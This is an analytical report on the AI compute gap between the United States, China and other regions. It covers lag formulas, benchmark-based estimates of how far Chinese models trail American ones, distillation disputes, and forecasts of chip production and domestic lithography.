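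A larger problem is that Europe 2031 argues foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that *owns* a meaningful share of the world's compute, but its forecast counts all compute located in Europe, whoever owns it. In its more ambitious scenario, Europe's share reaches 15% by 2031, partly by attracting American AI companies. Those companies' data centres would increase Europe's leverage as a host, but European developers might not be able to use them.

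### South Korea, India and Malaysia

Europe 2031 projects that all countries outside Europe, the United States and China will together have about 11% of the world's compute by the end of the decade. Their position depends heavily on how fast they can build compute capacity.

South Korea had no major publicly known AI cluster in operation as of June 2026, despite announced sites of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt. Its grid is the main obstacle. More than half of its power upgrades in recent years have run late, and a transmission line to the capital region, originally due in 2019, is eight years behind schedule.

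India has announced three sites, of 3, 1 and 1 gigawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that building a year faster would lift the country from fifth to second place in their ranking. The American company Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt data centre in Mumbai, while OpenAI powered up the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in thirteen months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to India, because Colt's six years include the time between buying the land and getting approval.

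Malaysia connects data centres faster than most of Europe and already hosts much foreign compute, some of it rented by Chinese companies. The new American rule threatens that business and may leave Malaysia with more American tenants and fewer Chinese ones, but neither change would give Malaysian developers their own chips.

### Whether any of them could train a frontier model

All these countries could carry out a training run of 10^25 operations, which would take 4,000 B300s about a month. The chips would cost about $160 million and need less than 10 megawatts.

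Today's largest models need far more, about 50,000 GB300s according to a reported estimate by DeepSeek's founder. The chips alone would cost about $2 billion and draw about 105 megawatts. The first phase in Abu Dhabi could power that many, and Europe as a whole has several times as much compute. But Europe's chips are spread across many sites, owners and customers, and a developer also needs compute for experiments.

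No developer outside the United States and China is publicly known to control enough compute for all of this. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's database of notable models to show that the two countries account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. Its chart assigns models to the countries associated with them, so a European model trained on rented American chips would still count as European. The small share left for other countries therefore suggests that few developers there make up for the lack of local compute by renting abroad.

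The UAE will probably be the first of these countries to have enough chips on its soil to train a frontier model. But training an Emirati model would require capacity on the campus that OpenAI doesn't lease, as well as American consent, which is uncertain. CNAS recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and offering other partners less powerful compute.

European developers have fewer legal obstacles. A single gigafactory with 94,000 B300s could handle a final training run as large as today's largest if one developer got most of the chips for several months. But the first gigafactories are years away, and frontier runs will probably be larger by then. Operators also replace AI servers every three to six years, so a European developer that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to keep buying American-designed chips.

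## From a compute ratio to a delay in training models

American developers have about ten times as much compute as Chinese developers, and common estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind. The simplest way to convert the compute ratio into a time lag gives a longer delay of a year and a half to two years. Part of the difference between the two estimates comes from how analysts measure the lag. Much of the rest arises because, once one developer has reached a level of capability, the compute others need to match it falls over time.

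### The lag formula

Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year. Then t years ago the leader had 1/g^t of what it has now. A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute is where the leader was when g^t equalled R, so

lag in years = ln R / ln g

Faster growth makes the lag shorter, because the leader passed the follower's present level more recently.

The value of g depends on what the ratio compares. For the world's total AI compute, g is about 3.3, and for the amount added each year it is about 2.5. For frontier training runs, Epoch AI's long-run estimate of g is about 5, but more recent figures suggest somewhat slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. The two models were released 28 months apart, so the compute used in the largest known training run grew 3.9-fold a year.

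| What grows | Growth per year | Lag if R = 10 | Lag if R = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs, long-run estimate | 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |
| Largest known run, GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 3.9-fold | 1.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Total compute in place | 3.3-fold | 1.9 years | 2.7 years |
| Compute added each year | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |

The 25 to 1 ratio compares one year's chip production, so it belongs with the last row. The first three rows make more sense for the 10 to 1 ratio between the leading developers, and they give a lag of 1.4 to 1.9 years.

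This lag measures how long ago the leader had the compute the follower has now. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level depends on the follower's own growth. If American compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, Chinese compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and China has a tenth as much compute, then China is 1.9 years behind but needs 2.5 years to reach the present American level.

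The formula can also convert a delay into a compute ratio. A seven-month lag corresponds to a ratio of only 2.0 if compute grows 3.3-fold a year, or 2.6 if it grows 5-fold. So either Chinese models are further behind than they look, or their developers get much more out of each operation than the formula accounts for.

### How analysts measure the capability lag

No single test covers everything a model can do, so the most careful estimates combine many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The usual method, item response theory, comes from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

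probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model one unit above solves it 73% of the time. Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. Models don't all have to take the same tests, and a hard task gives more information about a strong model than an easy task does.

Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. It looks up when an American model first reached the score of the best Chinese model. It found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14.

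The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), reached a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April. It fitted the same kind of statistical model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as models only two months old.

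Most of that disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the mathematics contests, V4 was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. But it was more than 30 points behind on three tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. It scored 44% against 78% at rewriting programs in another language, 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles, and 32% against 71% on hacking challenges. Two of these three tests use private tasks, which developers can't easily train for.

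CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the outcome, but CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly.

Easy tests can hide a gap in the same way. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports Stanford HAI's finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. That percentage can't be read as a length of time. On a set of hard science questions, V4 got two and a half times as many wrong as GPT-5.5, even though their scores of 90% and 96% look close.

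### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and many observers thought China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking of front-end coding. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* recounts that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

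The most detailed check is *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01. Moonshot had published results for its K3 model on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested long documents, hacking, biology or chemistry. The model's documentation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), shows that on some tests Moonshot also ran K3 with its own coding software while taking rivals' scores from other testers.

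Using Epoch AI's method and the first available results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3. That puts K3 between two OpenAI models that were 5.3 and 4.4 months old. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to agents and short coding problems, the lag was under two months.

| Model and measure | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|
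| DeepSeek V4, DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4, CAISI's benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3, ECI, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Chinese and American ECI trend lines, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Average of Chinese models since 2023, ECI | 7 months |

Hacking was one of K3's weak points. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In a second test, each model tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases and K3 in none. These were early results on few benchmarks, but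 the differences are too large to be noise.

ECI scores give only a rough estimate of a single model's lag. According to Epoch AI, the American frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is equivalent to about 26 days. The 90% interval for K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2, which is equivalent to nearly four months. It is therefore hard to tell a five-month lag from an eight-month lag using one model's score, and the seven-month average is more reliable than any figure for K3.

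A backward-looking lag can also understate how far ahead the leader is. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares models whose parameters anyone can download, including most of the best Chinese ones, with models whose parameters are kept private. The average lag since January was four months, but the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to cover. When a leader makes a sudden jump, the gap in points widens at once, while the lag in months grows only as time passes.

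### American models that the public hasn't seen

Comparisons of public models leave out models that laboratories have not released to the public. The clearest example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which employees could use from 24 February 2026 and selected organisations from 7 April. The public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 in June. A comparison of public models would therefore date that level of capability three and a half months too late.

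This hardly affects the backward-looking lag for K3, because K3 was well below Mythos Preview and the American models at K3's level were public. It matters more for the forward-looking lag. scaling01 put Mythos Preview's ECI at about 161 and extended the trends of individual Chinese laboratories. On those trends, Moonshot and Zhipu would each reach that score in late December 2026, nearly nine months after the April release. The trend for all Chinese models gave a lag of 11 months. Counting from February, when Anthropic's employees had the model, adds another month and a half.

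In July scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so strong partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their next models. Later rankings fit that explanation well. By 8 December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 4 points in January.

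Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis has since changed its index. Non-public questions now make up 60% of the index and complex agent tasks 55%, with some overlap. But part of the increase came from new American models. The gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1.

So the lag is probably closer to eight months than to five, and somewhat longer if measured from when a laboratory first has a model. This is still much shorter than the formula predicts.

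### How large the training runs are

Chinese laboratories' final training runs are not nearly as large as American ones, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that they put a larger share of their compute into each final run. In the table below, the compute figures for models up to 2025 come from Epoch AI, the one for LongCat-2.0 from Meituan's own numbers, and the one for Kimi K3 from Cunningham, who counted only pre-training.

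| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (10^24 operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 15 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |
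| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | June 2026 | About 10 | |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | About 24 | About 156 |

Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative, and American developers have disclosed little about their largest runs since. Kimi K3 took about a twentieth of the compute of Grok 4, which was a year older, and about as much as GPT-4, which was more than three years older. Even if the estimates contain large errors, China is clearly further behind in the size of training runs than the formula predicts from total compute.

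Chinese laboratories could do larger runs if they gave up other work. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million B300s, at least 36 times as much as DeepSeek. That leaves DeepSeek with at most 50,000 B300s, or about 125,000 H100e. At 40% utilisation, a laboratory of that size could repeat Kimi K3's pre-training in six days:

2.4 × 10^25 ÷ (125,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 5.6 days

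DeepSeek would need about 117 days for a training run as large as Grok 4's, if it used all its chips and left none for customers or research. OpenAI could do it in just over three days. DeepSeek's real time would be longer, because its chips are of several types and probably in several places. Concentrating compute could therefore shorten the lag in future, but it does little to explain why the lag has been short so far.

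### Cheaper training and shared methods

The table also shows that the link between compute and capability has become weak. DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute, though the comparison favors R1 because it reasons at length before it answers, while the tested version of Grok 3 did not. Kimi K3 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 with about the same training compute.

Better methods, such as cleaner training data, more efficient model designs and reinforcement learning (training on graded attempts at tasks), reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that for language models this requirement halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of nearly three each year.

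This changes the formula. If methods improve by a factor of a each year and the follower has the same methods as the leader, capability depends on compute times efficiency, and the leader's total grows by g × a a year:

lag in years = ln R / (ln g + ln a)

If the leader has 10 times the follower's compute (R = 10) and algorithmic efficiency triples each year (a = 3), the lag falls from 1.4 years to about 10 months when compute grows 5-fold a year, and from 1.9 years to 12 months when it grows 3.3-fold a year. If the follower gets each new method six months late, the lag is two to three months longer.

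The revised formula gets much closer to the measured lag, but it depends on methods spreading quickly, as they clearly do among Chinese laboratories. In Kimi K3, 24 of the 93 attention layers (which relate each token to earlier ones) use a version of a memory-saving design that DeepSeek published in 2024, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. K3 is also a very sparse mixture-of-experts model, selecting 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or under 2%, compared with just over 3% in DeepSeek-R1. This sparsity is how Moonshot could train 2.8 trillion parameters in a run the size of GPT-4's.

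American laboratories publish less, but a follower that knows a goal is reachable can still skip many of the experiments the leader had to run. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published its training method.

Leading developers also use methods that need less compute. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.9 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than R1, and it scored almost the same on the ECI. Chinese developers had therefore at least matched OpenAI's efficiency at that scale seven months earlier, although OpenAI may not have used its best methods in a model it gave away.

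The revised formula gives a delay of 13 to 16 months if the compute ratio between training runs, about 20 to 1, is used instead of the ratio of total compute. This still leaves several months unexplained.

### Distillation

Distillation may account for some of them. A developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a weaker "student" model on them. Many companies distil their own large models to make smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models, a practice that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict.

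Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that training on the output of US models had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appealed to teams short of compute because they could reuse the result of one expensive query.

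Distillation saves little pre-training compute. An American government advisory refers to billions of tokens, but LongCat-2.0 was trained on more than 35 trillion. Even 100 billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 0.3% of that. The savings come in post-training. If a student model solves a hard problem only once in 200 tries, its developer has to generate and grade about 200 attempts to get one good example. A teacher model that usually succeeds can provide the example in one or two tries.

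The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued the advisory in September 2026. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that it also listed the American models each company had targeted. CyberScoop quotes its strongest claim, that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year.

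China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The ministry defended the technique in general but did not establish what the six companies had done. In private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no specific promises.

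Even if distillation happened, it is unclear how much it helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered as well.

K3's uneven abilities offer some support for the American view. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other work. American companies block many hacking requests in their public models, so a model distilled from them can't copy the answers. But Moonshot may simply have trained K3 less for hacking, which would produce the same result.

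The timing doesn't support the strongest version of the claim. DeepSeek-R1's ECI score in January 2025 fell between those of OpenAI models that were one and four months old. Eighteen months later, K3 lagged by four to five months. If large-scale distillation began in late 2024, as the advisory states, it hasn't shortened the lag since R1, though the lag might have grown without it. Copying alone also can't explain how K3 beat every American model at front-end coding.

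Distillation also involves a delay, because developers can only distill a model they can access. If a laboratory keeps its best model private for several months, its imitators must wait that long to start copying it.

### Experiments, reinforcement learning and users

In 2025 Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued that the compute shortage caused by export controls would limit the total amount of AI work China could do, such as how many experiments its researchers could run and how many users and agents its companies could serve. He argued that the controls would not stop China from producing individual models close to the American ones.

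A follower can narrow the gap in final training runs by putting a larger share of its compute into them, but this widens the gap in compute for everything else. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and puts 10 into its final training run, while the follower has 10 units and puts in 5. The leader's run is only twice as large, but the leader has 90 units left for everything else and the follower has 5, a ratio of 18 to 1.

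Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development and the rest mostly to serving users. Most of the research money went to experiments, such as testing a new model design at small scale before a full run, and only a minority went to the final training runs of released models. A laboratory that runs fewer experiments has to drop ideas untested or wait longer to find out which ones work, and it can copy another laboratory's results only after that laboratory has produced them.

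Reinforcement learning needs more compute as tasks get longer, because the model has to generate every attempt in full. CAISI allowed models up to about a million tokens per software task. For a model like LongCat-2.0, which uses about 48 billion parameters per token, generating that many tokens takes about 10^17 operations. Training on a million such tasks with 100 attempts each would take about 10^25 operations, as much as LongCat's whole pre-training. The chips would also run less efficiently than in pre-training, because most of this work is decode, in which the model generates tokens one at a time.

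Serving users is the hardest use of compute to postpone. A training run can take three months instead of one, but customers won't wait three times as long for an answer, and demand rises with every new user.

Chinese developers have described much the same problem. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could put a great deal of compute into next-generation research, while his own team was short of compute because serving customers took most of what it had. DeepSeek's reported limits on non-paying users in November and its plan to buy 160,000 Huawei chips mainly to run its models suggest that it faces the same problem.

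They have also complained about the training run itself, which fits Heim's argument less well. In its December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using fewer training operations than the leading American models. Reasoning skills may take less compute to acquire than broad knowledge, which a model has to learn from a very large amount of text.

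The evidence from prices is mixed. In April CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. By December Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, five times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and scored 15 points lower. Scarce compute would push up Chinese prices, but so would models that use more tokens per answer, and scaling01 found in July that K3 reasoned less efficiently than American models.

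Chinese laboratories can ease the pressure of limited compute by publishing a model's parameters, which lets others run it on their own chips, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 on H200s and B200s. The model can then reach far more users than its developer could serve, but the developer gives up much of the revenue and gets no extra compute for experiments or reinforcement learning.

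## Forecasting when the gap will narrow

A forecast that the compute gap will narrow can mean that the ratio of US to Chinese compute will fall, that the time lag will shorten, or that the absolute difference will shrink. These three measures can move in opposite directions, even within a single forecast.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, puts 87% of the world's AI compute in the United States in 2026 and 11% in China. It expects shares of 84% and nearly 16% by the end of the decade, according to an earlier draft of Europe 2031's forecast, which compares them with shares of power. Europe 2031 estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the start of 2026 and will have about 370 in 2031. Combining the two gives:

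| | Start of 2026 | 2031 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American capacity | 26 GW | 311 GW | |
| Chinese capacity | 3.3 GW | 59 GW | |
| Ratio | 7.9 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 | Narrows |
| Absolute difference | 23 GW | 252 GW | Widens |
| Time lag | 1.7 years | About 4 years | Widens |

China's lag behind the United States lengthens because American growth slows. Europe 2031 estimates that world capacity grew 3.4-fold a year in the past, so the United States had China's present capacity only 1.7 years ago. At today's rate of about 2.2-fold a year, the United States will have 59 gigawatts in early 2027, about four years before China does.

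The lag is the closest of the three to the delay in training models, but most forecasts give ratios or shares.

### The crossover formula

Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor of l each year and the follower's by a factor of f. The ratio R between them is then multiplied by l/f every year, and it reaches 1 after

T = ln R / (ln f − ln l)

years. If the follower grows no faster than the leader, they never cross.

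Starting from a ratio of 8 to 1 at the end of 2026, the formula gives:

| China's growth per year | American growth per year | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 2.2-fold | Never |
| 2.2-fold | 2.0-fold | 2048 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 2036 |
| 3.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 2032 |

The first row is closest to current estimates. The Institute for Progress forecast that the compute available to Chinese developers would grow 1.9-fold in 2027, and it made that forecast before the US government restricted rentals.

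The growth rates matter much more than the starting ratio. In the third row, halving the ratio to 4 to 1 would bring parity forward by about three years, while cutting China's growth from 2.5-fold to 2.2-fold would delay it by twelve. The forecast is therefore less sensitive to China's starting point, which nobody knows precisely. The supply and demand methods that ChinaTalk describes both gave about 2.8 million H100e, but ChinaTalk is confident only that this is the right order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress puts the figure at 4.6 million.

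### Supply models

Supply models estimate how many chips each side can make and multiply that number by the speed of each chip. McGuire uses estimates of chip production and the companies' roadmaps to calculate that Huawei will produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2027, or 2% in the high case. Epoch AI starts earlier in the supply chain, with memory wafers, and extends its estimates to 2030.

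In Epoch AI's model, if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Nvidia's lead over Huawei in yearly production falls from about 200 to 1 in 2026 to about 100 to 1 in 2028. If the ratio keeps halving every two years, the two companies' yearly production will be equal in about 2041.

That date is sensitive to small changes in the estimate. If the 2028 ratio were 110 instead of 100, parity would come in about 2044. The choice of starting point matters even more. With memory from all sources, the 2026 ratio is only about 25 to 1, so the gap would widen fourfold if China had only domestically made HBM by 2028. The real 2028 ratio should be lower than 100 to 1, since Huawei will probably still have some smuggled HBM and can use slower memory.

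Epoch AI makes a rougher and deliberately optimistic calculation for 2030. It assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with 384 gigabytes of memory per chip. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. If Nvidia's output stayed at the level Epoch AI expects for 2028, it would be about seven times Huawei's.

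Nvidia is unlikely to stop growing. With Huawei at 15 million H100e, the ratio in 2030 depends on Nvidia's growth as follows:

| Nvidia's yearly growth after 2028 | Nvidia's output in 2030 | Ratio to Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million H100e | 7 to 1 |
| 1.25-fold | 156 million | 10 to 1 |
| 1.5-fold | 225 million | 15 to 1 |
| 2.1-fold, as in 2026–2028 | 435 million | 29 to 1 |

The estimate for Huawei may also be too high. Epoch AI cites estimates that China will start 1.4 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030. If 30% of those went to HBM, Huawei would make about 8 to 13 million H100e.

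Logic dies could become a limit on production, as memory already is. The optimistic case requires 3 to 4.5 million Ascend 980s. Epoch AI assumes that each is eight times as fast as a 950, which would take nearly seven times as much silicon on a process 20% denser. At the yields in the earlier example, making them would require between 83,000 and 125,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that SMIC's total advanced capacity would be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. Better yields would reduce the number of wafers needed, and Huawei's own factories would add capacity.

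Extending the optimistic case far beyond 2030 would also be a mistake. In that case, Huawei's output grows almost fourfold a year after 2028, largely because memory makers move factory space to HBM. HBM's share of their wafers rises from 9% in 2026 to 30% in 2030, and can then rise only about threefold more. If Nvidia's output grew 1.5-fold a year, Huawei would catch up with Nvidia around 2033 if it kept up fourfold growth, or around 2039 if its growth slowed to twofold a year after 2030.

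### Share projections and market forecasts

Share projections estimate directly how the world's compute will be divided, without first estimating factory output. Europe 2031 projects that China's share will rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031, a figure taken from then-unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. At the pace in the first table of this section, American and Chinese capacity would be equal around 2050.

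These shares overstate China's computing capacity because they measure power rather than speed. If Chinese chips still do half as much computing per watt as American chips in 2031, 16% of the world's power would provide only about 9% of its rated speed, and the American lead would be between 10 and 11 to 1. More efficient Ascend chips would narrow the difference between the two measures.

McGuire cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the large American cloud companies would go from spending seven times as much as their Chinese competitors in 2025 to nine times as much by 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If so, nine times the spending would buy about 14 times the compute.

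Official Chinese figures measure compute in exaflops (EFLOPS), each a million trillion operations per second. Tao (2025) reports in *China's AI compute centers* that China had 788 EFLOPS at FP16 in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100e. The research firm IDC projected 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of that year and 2,782 by 2028, growth of only 39% a year. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's current compute already equals IDC's figure for 2028, so the IDC series probably leaves out many chips.

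China's industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, backed by $532 billion of planned investment over five years (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). If the target is also measured in FP16, it equals about 10 million H100e. That is less than Huawei alone would make in 2030 in Epoch AI's optimistic case, so reaching the target would not bring China near parity.

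Forecasts of China's self-sufficiency in chips cover domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market, not the size of the compute gap. Tom's Hardware reports that analysts expect that share to reach 90%. China could reach it and still fall further behind the United States in compute if the Chinese market stayed small.

### How earlier forecasts have done

The best record to check is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which was written for *AI 2027* and gives detailed yearly figures. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) also makes some testable predictions about individual chips.

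| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 Chinese AI chips in 2025 | About 800,000 from Huawei alone |
| Dean, April 2025 | 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025 | About 20 million |
| Dean, April 2025 | 40 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2026 | On course for about 55 million |
| Dean, April 2025 | Leading laboratory uses an average of 1 million H100e in 2025 | OpenAI went from about 0.4 to 1.7 million during the year |
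| Dean, April 2025 | China's four largest technology companies own 8–9% of world compute through 2027 | All Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | United States has about five times China's compute through 2027 | Eight or nine times in late 2026 |
| Blablová and Rahman, July 2025 | Chinese chips could match Western memory bandwidth in the next generation | Ascend 950DT has half the B300's bandwidth |

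The Commerce Department's error was the largest. Its ceiling covered all of China, where TrendForce later counted eight times as many chips.

Dean's forecast of the world total for 2025 was close. The projection for 2026 looks too low, because about 14 million of the 20 million H100e in place at the end of 2025 were added that year, and additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Dean overestimated the largest training runs, however, expecting a run of 10^27 operations to finish by May 2025. That is twice the size of Grok 4, which came out two months after that date and is still the largest run with a public estimate.

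Dean expected China's share of AI compute to stay at roughly 12%, counting chips that Chinese companies use as well as those they own. Epoch AI found that the share Chinese companies own has been falling. Smuggled and rented chips make up some of the difference but probably not all of it.

Blablová and Rahman based their prediction about memory on bandwidth trends, which showed growth of 24% a year for Chinese chips and 13% for others. But Nvidia's B200 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of the Ascend 910C, and by the crossover formula, closing that gap at those rates would take about ten years. Nvidia then increased bandwidth faster, from 8 TB/s on Blackwell to 22 TB/s on Rubin. Blablová and Rahman's main conclusion, that China would stay at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, still looks right.

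Forecasters have underestimated how many chips Huawei could make but still overestimated how well China would keep up, because American companies added compute even faster.

Company statements have been less reliable. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* quotes Huawei board member Tao Jingwen as saying in August 2025 that Chinese hardware companies should already be able to largely overcome the American restrictions on compute. A year later, Huawei acknowledged that it couldn't meet demand even in China. Geopolitechs also relayed a Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, but Patel and colleagues' estimates imply growth of about a third.

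### When China could make its own lithography machines

Progress in domestic lithography is the development most likely to change how fast China's compute grows. Domestic DUV machines would let China make more chips at its current level of technology without relying on imports, and EUV machines would let it make better ones.

In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) base their starting estimate on ASML's history. They count only large-scale commercial chip production, since a machine that makes a few working chips in a laboratory may still be many years from use in a factory. ASML took 13 years to get from test machines to commercial production, and the same pace from the 2025 Shenzhen prototype would lead to commercial production in 2038. They anchor their forecast in the late 2030s for EUV and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV, the most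 advanced kind of DUV, which puts water between the lens and the wafer.

This method's weakness is that it relies on a single company. China can copy ASML's technical choices and has strong state support, which suggests an earlier date. But it would also have to replace many of the thousands of specialised suppliers that ASML could draw on, which suggests a later one.

Within weeks, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) identifies the company as Shanghai Aishengna and reports that it had delivered its first five machines, which chipmakers were testing.

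This is consistent with the mid-2030s forecast, because five machines in testing are not large-scale production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) gives a target of five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year, so meeting that target would replace only a ninth of those imports. Still, the first deliveries make a date before the mid-2030s more likely than it looked in June.

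Other forecasts of Chinese EUV are hard to compare because they use different milestones. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's machines were pre-commercial for 13 years, so Patel's prediction is compatible with commercial production anywhere from the early 2030s to 2043. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. An analyst's comparison in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* would imply commercial production in about 2040 if China moved at ASML's pace.

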